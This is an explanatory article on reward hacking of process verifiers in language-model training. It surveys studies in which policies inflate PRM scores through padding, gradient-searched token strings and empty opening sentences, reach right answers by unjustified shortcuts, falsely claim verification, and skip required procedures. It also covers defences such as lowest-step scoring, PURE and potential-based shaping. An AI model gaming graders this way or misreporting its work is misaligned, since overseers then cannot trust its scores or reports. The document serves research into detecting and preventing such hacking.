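# Reward Hacking of Process Verifiers and the Robustness of Rule-Based Validators

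## What process verifiers check and why they can be gamed

A process verifier checks how an AI system does a piece of work. It may score the steps of a mathematical solution, the searches behind a research report, or the way a program handled its data. Developers use these checks to judge finished work and to produce the scores a model learns from during training. In both uses, a system can sometimes pass the check without doing the work.

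*GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical example to explain why its test environment for data-science agents keeps its checklist hidden. In the example, an agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools, has to make predictions from a table with missing values. A careful analyst would count the missing values, then fill or drop them before fitting a model. To encourage this, the designers give credit for "inspecting missing values" whenever the agent runs the command that counts them. The agent runs the command, collects the credit and fits its model while ignoring the count.

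In this case, the policy is the agent, which chooses the actions, and a rollout is one complete attempt at the task, including every command. The credit is the proxy reward, the score the policy is trained or told to raise. It stands in for the true reward, which is the quality the designers want, here a model built on properly handled data. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. Some authors use the term only when the true reward falls, so by their definition the idle count would not be reward hacking as long as it did no damage.

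Real agents come close to this hypothetical. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) put a deliberately misleading analysis of the dataset into the working context of two agents to see whether it would change anything. One of them, AIDE, acknowledged the analysis in 21% of cases and let it affect the choice of variables in 5%. Such agents are normally instructed to skip exploratory analysis, which explains some of this neglect. In a trace from *MLToolBench* (2026), an agent running on Claude counted the missing values in a file at step 3, edited its program, and counted them again at step 21. The file had not changed and the second count gave the same result, but a rule that credits every inspection would have rewarded both counts.

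### What each kind of check takes in

An outcome verifier checks only the final result, for example by comparing an answer with a known solution or running a program against tests. Process verifiers score the steps, and they come in three kinds.

A process reward model (PRM) is a learned grader. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes its inputs as the problem, the steps so far and the current step, and its output as a score for the current step. Some PRMs output only the score, while others write a critique first and derive the score from it. Either way, the score is a prediction learned from examples of graded steps, so a fluent but wrong step can score highly. PRMs can also miss facts that lie outside the text. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes "silent errors" in data analysis, where code runs without raising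 an error but produces a wrong result. A grader that reads the code without running it is unlikely to detect them.

A rubric judge is a language model that grades work against a list of criteria, usually giving reasons for each grade. It often receives much more information than a PRM. The judge in *AdaPRA* (2026), a system for data-science competitions, is an agent with a terminal. It receives the competition description, the files of the agent it is grading, the transcripts of current and earlier attempts, and the accuracy estimates that agent has reported. It runs at intervals during the attempt, so each grade applies to the work as it stands at that moment. The judge has to rely on the reported accuracy unless it repeats the run.

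Coded rules, or rule-based validators, check specified inputs, such as a command, a file or a log, and pass or fail the work by explicit conditions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts them with PRMs. A rule needs no graded examples, and it checks its conditions directly instead of predicting a result as a PRM does. When a condition concerns structure, such as the type of an output, the check can be exhaustive. However, a rule misses anything its conditions leave out. The missing-values rule works as written, because the command did run, but it has no condition covering what should happen next.

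### How scores turn into training

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model produces responses, an automated check accepts or rejects them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. The check is normally an outcome verifier. But *SCOPE-RL* (2026) points out that group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method from 2024, works with any numerical score. A process score can therefore be used instead.

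GRPO starts by having the policy attempt the same task several times. A verifier scores each rollout. The method then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The result is the rollout's advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size. (Full implementations also limit how far the policy may move in one update.)

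Here is an invented group of four rollouts from the missing-values task, scored by a checklist that rewards visible inspection.

| Rollout | What the agent did | Proxy reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Counted the missing values, ran several other inspections, used none of them | 0.8 | +1.34 |
| B | Counted the missing values and filled them | 0.6 | +0.45 |
| C | Filled the missing values without printing a count | 0.4 | −0.45 |
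| D | Neither counted nor filled them | 0.2 | −1.34 |

The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Training most strongly reinforces A, which did nothing useful, and discourages C, which did the work but skipped the formalities.

If a stricter checklist took 0.2 off every score, the average would drop to 0.3, but each rollout would stay the same distance from it, so the advantages would not change. Halving every score would not change them either. A verifier that is too generous to every rollout by the same amount therefore does no harm here, and making it uniformly stricter would not help. But if the scores of A and B were swapped, the policy would learn to fill in the gaps. The policy learns only from the order of the rollouts and the relative differences between their scores.

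If all four rollouts score 0.8, the scores give the model nothing to learn from. Every difference from the average is zero, and so is the standard deviation, which leaves the formula undefined; standard implementations set the advantages to zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that advantages within a group always sum to zero, so the method can learn only from differences between scores in the group. Once every rollout includes the counting command, that checklist item no longer separates one rollout from another, and it does not discourage the empty habit.

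When the reward is a plain pass or fail, GRPO gives rare passes extra weight. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, calculate that a passing rollout's advantage equals the square root of the ratio of failures to passes in its group. In a group of four, a passing rollout gets an advantage of 1 if two pass and 1.73 if it is the only one, and a single pass in a group of sixteen gets 3.87. The formula does not depend on how the rollout reached its answer, so a lucky guess at a multiple-choice question gets as much weight as a derivation.

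### Why developers began to check steps

Outcome rewards are blunt. Mishra and colleagues' derivation has every token of a rollout receiving the same credit when the reward comes only at the end, so a solution that succeeds through one good step has its filler reinforced along with it. Scores for individual steps promise to locate the success or the mistake. (Adding them up into one number per rollout, as in the table above, gives most of that precision away again.)

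The older motive for checking steps was that models reached right answers by bad reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first full comparison, on grade-school problems. Supervising final answers and supervising steps led to similar rates of wrong answers, but different rates of faulty reasoning behind correct ones. Among correctly answered problems, the best earlier system had a faulty step in 14.0%, compared with 3.4% for the best system in the study. Reaching the lower rate required either feedback on steps or a reward model that had learned to imitate that feedback.

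Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then trained a PRM at OpenAI on 800,000 human labels of individual steps. They used it to choose the best of many solutions to each problem in a sample from MATH, a set of competition problems. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of them, well ahead of a grader trained on outcomes. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions against the grader, and choosing among existing solutions puts much less pressure on a grader than training a policy to maximize its scores. Liu and colleagues find the advantage of PRMs less clear in reinforcement learning, and report that PRMs can suffer severe reward hacking there.

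Agents that act in an environment gave developers another reason to check the process. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked at 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, earned a perfect outcome score on a customer-service benchmark. In 48 of them (83%), the agent had broken at least one required procedure. Most of the violations recorded for this model were less serious than that figure suggests, because they involved writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. More worryingly, the agent skipped the mandatory calculator and did the sum in prose 11 times.

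### Right answers that nobody derived

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) provides the fullest measurement of the gap in recent models. It defines solution hacking as reaching the correct final answer by searching, guessing or recalling at the step the problem was designed to test. The shortcut must replace an essential step, bypass the ability under test, and leave the answer without independent support, so differing from the reference solution is not enough. One model, asked for the longest tour through 1,038 evenly spaced points on a circle, asserted a formula as "known", checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038 without arguing that the formula holds in general.

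Another example from Ren and colleagues is less convincing. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model used search instead of number theory. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so a match proves the answer correct. Whether the method is illegitimate depends on what the problem's author wanted to test, and experts could reasonably disagree about that.

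For the audit, 21 experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions as hacked or clean, with one expert per solution. The team used 180 labels to tune a panel of three language models and kept 120 for testing. The panel votes on each solution without access to the reference answer, and no model votes on its own work. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the hacks they confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions.

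The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists. These figures include solutions with wrong answers. Among answers marked correct on the two harder sets, the hacked share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model included as a weak reference, with GPT-5.5 at 21.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 23.7%. Ren and colleagues treat all the rates as lower bounds because the panel's misses outnumber its false alarms. That is reasonable where hacks are common, but where they are rare, the panel has many more clean solutions to flag by mistake, and a figure like 8.2% could just as easily be too high.

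Ren and colleagues also told three of the models not to take shortcuts and let them abstain. Under the strictest version of the instruction, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of solutions both correct and free of hacks fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. So more than half of the lost accuracy came from solutions that used shortcuts, and the rest came from hack-free solutions that the instruction also suppressed.

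Ren and colleagues tested a step-by-step checker on solutions with correct answers. It distinguished hacked solutions from honest ones poorly, passing 14.7% of the hacked solutions and flagging 53.0% of the honest ones for local slips. A hacked solution can pass because a numerical search carried out correctly contains no wrong step. They suspect that training on final answers causes the hacking, since guessing and checking always beats giving up under such training, but they have not run the training experiment that would test this.

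### The trace and the work

All of these checks operate on a trace of the work, which may be the text of a solution, a log of commands or a file. A policy can often produce the trace without doing the work. In one solution from the same audit, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, although the number equals 23² × 1867. An automatic auditor accepted the claim, and a human expert caught the error by doing the arithmetic. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as one of compression. An evaluator reduces many features of the work to a single score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score.

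*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that even a complete training record cannot reveal whether a verifier is accepting wrong responses. The paper considers a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response, and compares a case in which everything it accepts is correct with one in which some of it is wrong. The verifier gives the same scores in both cases, so training proceeds in the same way, and the record of responses, scores and gradients has the same statistical distribution. Reward can also rise while correctness falls. For example, if acceptance climbs from 60% to 80% of responses while the wrong share of accepted responses climbs from 10% to 40%, correct responses fall from 54% to 48% of the total. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the verifier, which the paper gets from audits that reveal whether sampled responses are truly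 correct.

Designers can also make the trace harder to fake. Some tasks in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, require the agent to replace outdated functions, which trigger warnings when the program runs. An agent could change a setting to silence the warnings and leave a clean log. The benchmark's verifier captures the warnings inside the running program, where the setting has no effect, so the agent has to remove the functions, whereas an agent can fake the inspection of missing values with one line of code.

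## Learned models that grade reasoning steps

A process reward model learns from graded steps, and how developers obtain those grades determines what its scores mean.

### How a PRM learns to grade

Most PRMs start out as ordinary language models. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design, in which a special marker follows each step of the solution. At each marker, a small added network turns the language model's internal state into probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect", and the probability of "correct" is the step's score.

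The training examples are solutions with the first wrong step marked. Later steps get no label, because it is unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on a mistake. Suppose the model gives three steps scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The probability it assigns to a first error at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.50, and the probability of no error is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.22. If step 3 is marked as the first error, training raises the first two scores and lowers the third.

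Marking steps by hand is expensive. PRM800K, the dataset of labels behind Lightman and colleagues' PRM, covers just 12,000 problems, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). Math-Shepherd, an early open PRM, used a cheaper source. It learned from labels that record whether a step can still lead to the known answer, which a program estimates by having a model finish the solution many times from that step. Rahman and colleagues instead had a language model check each solution sixteen times and took the majority verdict on every step. Those verdicts agreed with their own blind annotations on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

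Step labels are also skewed toward "correct". In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) count 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K as correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions. Wrong solutions usually contain several correct steps before the first error. They argue that a model trained on such data one step at a time learns to approve too many steps. On PRMBench, a test of step-level error detection, the widely used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B approved 95% of the correct steps and 69% of the wrong ones.

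### Last step or lowest step

A label based on continuations records whether the solution can still reach a correct answer, while a human label records whether the step itself is correct. The two can differ because a solver may recover from a wrong step or fail to reach the answer after a correct one.

The right way to score a whole solution depends on what its step scores estimate. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. If the scores estimate the chance of success, the solution's prospects fell at the second step and then recovered, so the last score, 0.9, summarizes the solution. If they estimate whether each step is correct, the second step is probably wrong, and the lowest score, 0.2, is the sensible summary.

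Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, apply this reasoning to two families of open PRM. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success, so they use its last score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so they use its lowest. (The convention is not universal. Gadetsky and colleagues train a first-error PRM and still rank finished solutions by the last score, because it did marginally better than the product of all the scores.)

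A model can exploit either way of reducing step scores to a single score. If a solution is scored by its last step, a convincing ending can make up for bad steps in the middle. Scoring it by its lowest-rated step gives no credit for progress, so the safest solution contains very little.

### Rewording and corrupting solutions

*Reward Under Attack* (ICML 2026) tests these graders in three tiers of increasing pressure. In the first tier, the edits are made without using the grader. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o make eight kinds of edits to solutions from ProcessBench, a collection in which human experts marked the first error. GPT-4o also checked that each edit had worked as intended, and the team inspected pairs of original and edited solutions whose scores differed by more than 0.5. They released the thousands of resulting pairs as PRM-BiasBench.

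Four of the edits do not change the mathematics. The other four damage the solution or its match with the question, so a good grader should lower the solution's score. The table shows the average change in score for the 7-billion-parameter version of each PRM.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
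| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Pair the solution with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording changed the great majority of scores by less than 0.1, but the graders were much less consistent at catching damage. Changing the numbers in the question left the solution exactly as fluent as before, yet it lowered Qwen's score by 0.85. The plain-language summary of *Reward Under Attack* concludes that the graders act "more like fluency detectors than genuine reasoning checkers", which goes too far for Qwen.

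Skywork's weak response to invented assumptions is also partly defensible, because its last score estimates whether the solution will reach the right answer. In the paper's example, the edit inserts "assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. If no later step uses the assumption, the final answer may still be right. A grader designed to find faulty steps should still flag the assumption.

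The results for mismatched questions are hard to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalizes the mismatch, with score changes clustered around −0.8, while Qwen mostly misses it. In the summary table, however, Qwen penalizes it more than Skywork does. The table lists a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25 for Skywork, which means at most 15% of its changes can be −0.8 or lower, so the text and the table cannot both be right. The table also contradicts a figure caption that says Qwen misses invented assumptions. The broad finding that detection is uneven still holds, but the mismatch result is not a sound basis for choosing between these two graders.

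### Adding steps

The harmless edits in this tier only change words within steps. Adding steps has a much larger effect. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) inserted redundant restatements and checks into solutions from a set of 4,687, about half of which contained a planted error. The insertions left the final answers unchanged but raised Qwen's score by more than a tenth in 47.6% of cases. Adding phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition" raised it by that much in 13.9%.

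Padding is material that raises a solution's score but contributes nothing to the solution. It works when the score is the average of the step scores. For example, adding four easy steps that score 0.95 to six steps that average 0.80 raises the average to 0.86. Padding cannot raise the lowest step score, because the weakest original step is still there.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, confirmed the difference on Qwen's PRM. They started from correct solutions to grade-school problems, changed the final answer to a wrong one, and counted an exploit whenever an edited version scored higher than the original. Under average scoring, they found 44 exploits across about 17% of the problems, with a largest gain of 0.294. Under lowest-step scoring, they found one. On harder problems, they found 19 under lowest-step scoring, but the largest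 gain was only 0.020, compared with 0.232 under average scoring. Filler with no content also worked, so the padding does not need to resemble verification.

### Searching for text that raises the score

The second tier of *Reward Under Attack* measures how much a deliberate search can raise the score. Tiwari and colleagues took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition. They used the grader's gradients, which show how changes to the input would affect the score, to search for one string of tokens that would raise the score on all eight. They then tested the string by adding it to solutions to eight AIME 2025 problems. The table shows the results for strings of 100 tokens.

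| Grader | AIME 2024, no string | AIME 2024, with string | AIME 2025, no string | AIME 2025, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The smallest grader gave flawed work nearly full marks when a string found by search was added, and the same string worked on problems the search had not used. Such strings consisted largely of formatting marks and connectives like "therefore". The larger Skywork model's scores barely changed, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to its size, though one pair of models is weak evidence for that.

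They also write that Qwen resists the attack entirely, and they credit lowest-step scoring. The explanation is plausible. Text added after a solution cannot raise a low score that is already there, so for Qwen they put the string before the solution, where it would have to improve the grade of every weak step that follows. But the search ended at 0.437, below the 0.658 it started from with no string, so its failure is little evidence of whether a better search would succeed.

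Eight problems is also very few. With no string added, Qwen's average score was 0.658 on one set of eight and 0.287 on the other. The 0.658 average is a weakness even without an attack, because those solutions were chosen for being flawed.

### Training on the score alone

The third tier is the most important for anyone who wants to train with a PRM, because nobody sets out to fool the grader. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using the PRM score as the only reward. They tracked how often its answers were correct but did not use this in training.

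With Skywork-1.5B as the grader, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning. With Qwen as the grader, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. That policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reply received full marks because the grader checks for errors and the reply contains none.

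Tiwari and colleagues then tried to separate style from content in the Skywork run. They had the trained policy solve AIME 2025 problems, reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics, and scored both versions. If the policy's higher reward came from better reasoning, rewording the solutions should not lower their scores.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
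| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, so 43% of the gain came from phrasing that the grader happened to score higher. The usual effect of rewording is too small to explain the drop, since rewording lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 in the first tier.

Little of the other 57% can reflect correct solutions, because accuracy on the training problems stayed below 4%. The policy may also have learned to exploit length, layout and the number of steps, which rewording leaves largely intact. Style in a broader sense could therefore account for more than the 43% that comes from wording.

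### Small policies and hard problems

The low accuracy may also be due to the policy's size, since models this small rarely solve AIME problems whatever the reward. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on easier problems with a standard check of the final answer, and it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems afterward. Accuracy in the runs by Tiwari and colleagues might have stayed just as flat with a perfect grader.

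The reward curve is better evidence of a flaw in the grader than the accuracy curve, because a sound grader would not have given an average of 0.8 to solutions that were nearly all wrong, regardless of what the policy could learn.

*VeriGate* also includes a fairer test, in which the training problems were ones the policies had a chance of solving. Agrawal, Liu and Huang trained one copy of each policy on answer checks and another on the product of Qwen's step scores. They then measured accuracy on two easier problem sets, GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) and MATH-500 (competition problems).

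| Policy and reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, answer checks | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| 1.5B, PRM score only | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| 7B, answer checks | 92.3% | 61.7% |
| 7B, PRM score only | 92.0% | 61.0% |

The small policy learned much less from the PRM score than from the other reward, even on problems it could solve. The choice of reward made almost no difference for the larger 7B policy. Stronger policies may have less need to hack the reward, or it may be that neither reward changed the 7B policy much. The comparison table lists no score for the untrained model, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

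A larger policy can still learn to exploit its grader, though. Gadetsky and colleagues trained policies on MATH problems using a conventional PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, with a reward close to the lowest step score. A 7B policy already specialized in mathematics collapsed in fewer than 50 training iterations, while a specialized 1.5B policy took several hundred. The collapsed policies answered with blank lines or a few stray characters, and the grader gave these answers a reward of about 0.65. The PRM failed even though the problems were easier than AIME and, in one case, the policy was larger.

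*VeriGate* also scores solutions with a different grader, Math-Shepherd. Solutions from a policy trained on Qwen's scores averaged 0.508 from Qwen but only 0.033 from Math-Shepherd. A second policy, which used the PRM only when answer checks gave no signal, averaged 0.201 from Qwen and 0.142 from Math-Shepherd. The gap between the first policy's two scores suggests that it had learned to write what Qwen in particular scores highly. But both policies were right on under 2% of the problems in this comparison, so the second policy's higher Math-Shepherd score does not show that it reasoned better.

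### Do newer graders have the same weaknesses?

The PRMs in *Reward Under Attack* date from 2024 and early 2025. Several newer PRMs write critiques, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls these generative PRMs. On PRMBench, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues found that critiques change the kinds of errors PRMs make more than they reduce the number of errors. ThinkPRM, a generative PRM, approved 49% of the wrong steps, compared with 69% for Qwen. GenPRM approved 26%, but it also rejected almost half of the correct steps.

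Written analysis may help a PRM more as a training reward than in finding errors. Rahman and colleagues trained two PRMs on the same automatically generated verdicts, one of which explains each verdict before giving it. A 7B policy averaged 47.4% accuracy on six benchmarks when trained with the explaining PRM as its reward, 44.1% with the plain PRM, and 43.9% with answer checks. Training on a PRM therefore need not end in collapse. Yet the plain PRM was better at finding errors, so accuracy on an error-finding benchmark is a poor guide to how well a grader will hold up as a reward.

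Rahman and colleagues still had to deal with policies that exploited the explaining PRM. To block some of these exploits, they use a coded rule that sets the reward to zero unless a solution contains exactly one marked answer with nothing after it.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without human labels or known answers, using the probabilities that a general language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. Both mathematics-specialized policies finished training on the PRM's scores with no sign of reward hacking. The smaller one was about 4 points more accurate than when it was trained with answer checks.

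A general-purpose 7B policy did find a way to game the verifier after about 100 iterations. It wrote one correct opening step and stopped, an exploit similar to the empty opening sentence but with some mathematics in it. When asked for the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, it split the equation into its two cases without solving either, and received a reward of 0.99.

To find out where the extra robustness came from, the researchers trained a conventional PRM on labels produced by the unsupervised PRM. The policy stopped giving blank answers and instead put its entire solution into one long step, which left the grader only one step to fault. Both versions were exploitable, but the result suggests that the labels influence which exploit a policy finds more than the training method does.

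### Training graders against attacks

One remedy for a PRM that misses unfamiliar errors is to train it on harder ones. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, produce these errors through a game between two language models, a generator and the PRM. The generator rewrites a correct step. It gains a point if the result is wrong and the PRM approves it, gets nothing if the PRM catches the error, and loses a point if the step is still correct. The PRM gains a point for each correct verdict and loses one for each mistake. Half of its training examples are correct steps and half are corrupted ones, including some from earlier versions of the generator so that the PRM can still detect older kinds of errors.

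Rewritten steps are labeled as wrong or not by automatically comparing their wording, names, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. A valid alternative step could fail this comparison, and the PRM would then learn to reject valid steps.

Juneja and colleagues report that solvers guided by this PRM were 3.4 percentage points more accurate than with the strongest rival PRM. Their main table does not quite support that figure. For one of the four solvers, the listed average rises by 12.6 points over the best trained rival, even though no single benchmark rises by more than 6.4. Averaging the listed scores directly gives a gain of about 2.3 points across the four solvers. The solvers were also not trained against the PRM, so this is a mild test of it.

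Shihab and Afrin tested a hardened grader more directly, by attacking it again. They fine-tuned Qwen's PRM on successful padding attacks, then searched for new exploits on 54 problems not used in the repair. The share of problems with an exploit fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the run. The worst remaining attack was still serious, with a gain of 0.18 to 0.21, down from 0.33 before the repair. All the attacks in this comparison were of one type, so the repaired grader may be no more resistant to other types.

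Some evidence suggests that hardening helps under training pressure, but it comes from reward models that grade whole answers rather than individual steps. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with hardened reward models drifted less from their starting point and that a language-model judge preferred their answers.

The nearest equivalent for PRMs is an experiment by Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, who retrained Qwen's PRM to rank a correct next step above a wrong one. Many of the wrong steps they used were later steps from the same solution, placed before they followed from the previous steps. These are hard to reject because they may be true. On PRMBench, retraining reduced the share of wrong steps the PRM approved from 69% to 47%, but increased the share of correct steps it rejected from 4% to 13%.

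A 1.5B policy trained with the retrained PRM as its reward reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K and 15.8% on MATH-500, compared with 31.2% and 14.2% with the original PRM. The figures for the original PRM match those in *VeriGate* exactly, so the new ones can reasonably be compared with the results for answer checks there, 71.1% and 39.8%. The retrained PRM closed about a quarter of the gap on GSM8K, the easier benchmark, and very little of it on MATH-500.

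## Turning step scores into a reward

Before a policy can train on a grader's step scores, a formula has to combine them into a reward. The formula can let the policy exploit the reward even when every score is fair.

Suppose a PRM gives each of three sound steps a score of 0.9. If the reward is the sum of the scores, the solution receives 2.7. If the policy also restates each step, the reward doubles to 5.4, because the restatements are true and deserve 0.9 as well. If the reward is the lowest score instead, both versions receive 0.9, so padding doesn't raise the reward. But a single empty sentence that scores 1.0, like the one the Qwen-graded policy learned to write, would receive a higher reward than either version.

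### Padding under summation

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5B policy with a reward that added the sum of a PRM's step scores to an answer check. The policy began to write steps that contained only a single word or an emoji, and one solution received a total reward of 146.42. The PRM scored vague opening steps too highly, such as "Understand pattern", which got 0.98. It gave the one-word steps at the end only 0.12 to 0.20, but each one still raised the total because the scores were summed. Accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2%, whereas training on answer checks alone raised it to 30.6%.

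Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step does not solve this. With a penalty of 0.5, the emoji steps no longer increase the total reward, but a restatement that scores 0.9 still adds 0.4. A penalty above 0.9 would also stop the sound steps from increasing the reward. Gao and colleagues tested a length penalty on artificially padded solutions and found that it could still favor the padding.

They propose two other remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so good steps get no reward and bad steps get a negative one. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's. These differences cancel when summed, so the total reward for a solution is the score of its first step. With both remedies, the policy reached 31.4%. This undid the damage, but the PRM then added less than a point to what answer checks achieved alone.

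### PURE and the minimum of future rewards

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, change how training assigns credit to steps. Reinforcement learning normally values a step by the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum of those rewards. If the lowest reward in a solution of n steps falls at step w, the value of step t is

min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

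PURE's PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. Suppose three steps score 0.4, −0.8 and 0.3. PURE assigns them values of −0.8, −0.8 and 0, so it discourages the mistake and the step that led to it, and gives no credit for what follows. Summation assigns them values of −0.1, −0.5 and 0.3, which encourages the third step even though it builds on an error. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is close to 1 for the lowest score and close to 0 for the others, and the existing training code then adds up the results.

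Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution from training, which had three planning steps followed by six solving steps, some of which were wrong. Under summation, the first planning step had a value of 2.54. Training would therefore make the planning more likely and the faulty solving less likely, and the policy could learn to plan without ever solving. Under PURE, every step became less likely, and the first wrong step had the largest decrease.

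When the step scores were summed, training of a 7B policy collapsed at step 25, even when the reward included some answer checks. By step 80, the policy averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Runs that used the minimum step score were still stable after 200 steps.

Cheng and colleagues describe three hacks, each with its own cause. One of them, thinking without solving, comes from summing step scores. For example, a policy asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use, but never calculated anything.

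Cheng and colleagues' policy learned to give one-step answers because of how they computed the baseline, the average that training subtracts to get an advantage. They averaged the process rewards per step, so solutions with more steps lost more in the subtraction. The policy stopped writing the blank lines that separate steps, and the process reward model then received the whole solution as a single step. Computing the baseline per token removed this incentive.

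The policy's zero-step answers consist of "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Taking the minimum step score does not help, as with the Qwen-graded policy's empty sentence. The PRM scores text from left to right, so it cannot detect that no solution will follow the harmless opening. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually ended in these answers, the main one at training step 270.

To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues supplied known answers for one tenth of the 8,000 training problems and added a reward of 1 for each correct answer to those problems. Training then remained stable. The resulting 7B policy scored 82.5% on AMC23, a set of competition problems, and averaged 53.3% over the five benchmarks. A policy trained with answer checks on every problem averaged 48.3%.

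AMC23, which has only 40 problems, accounts for 4.5 points of that 5-point lead. The policy trained with the mixed reward solved 33 of them, and the one trained with answer checks solved 24. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, which favors lucky results and leaves out the PRM-only policy's later collapse. (They list that policy's average as 49.3%, but its five scores average 48.3%.) Results on two other base models are more convincing, with the mixed reward ahead of its nearest rival by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

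### Rewarding a change of state

Reinforcement learning researchers met the same problem long before PRMs. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because it earned a reward for riding toward a goal but lost nothing for riding away from it.

Klassen's simplified version shows why. Each move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives -1, so the agent gains 1 from each round trip and can repeat it indefinitely. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move away from the goal, a round trip gives -2, as it did before the bonus.

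Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalized this repair as potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that typically estimates how promising the state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount, the factor by which the task reduces the value of later rewards. With no discounting (γ = 1), the extra rewards along a path from s₀ to s_N add up to

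[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. A path that returns to its starting state therefore adds no extra reward, however long it is.

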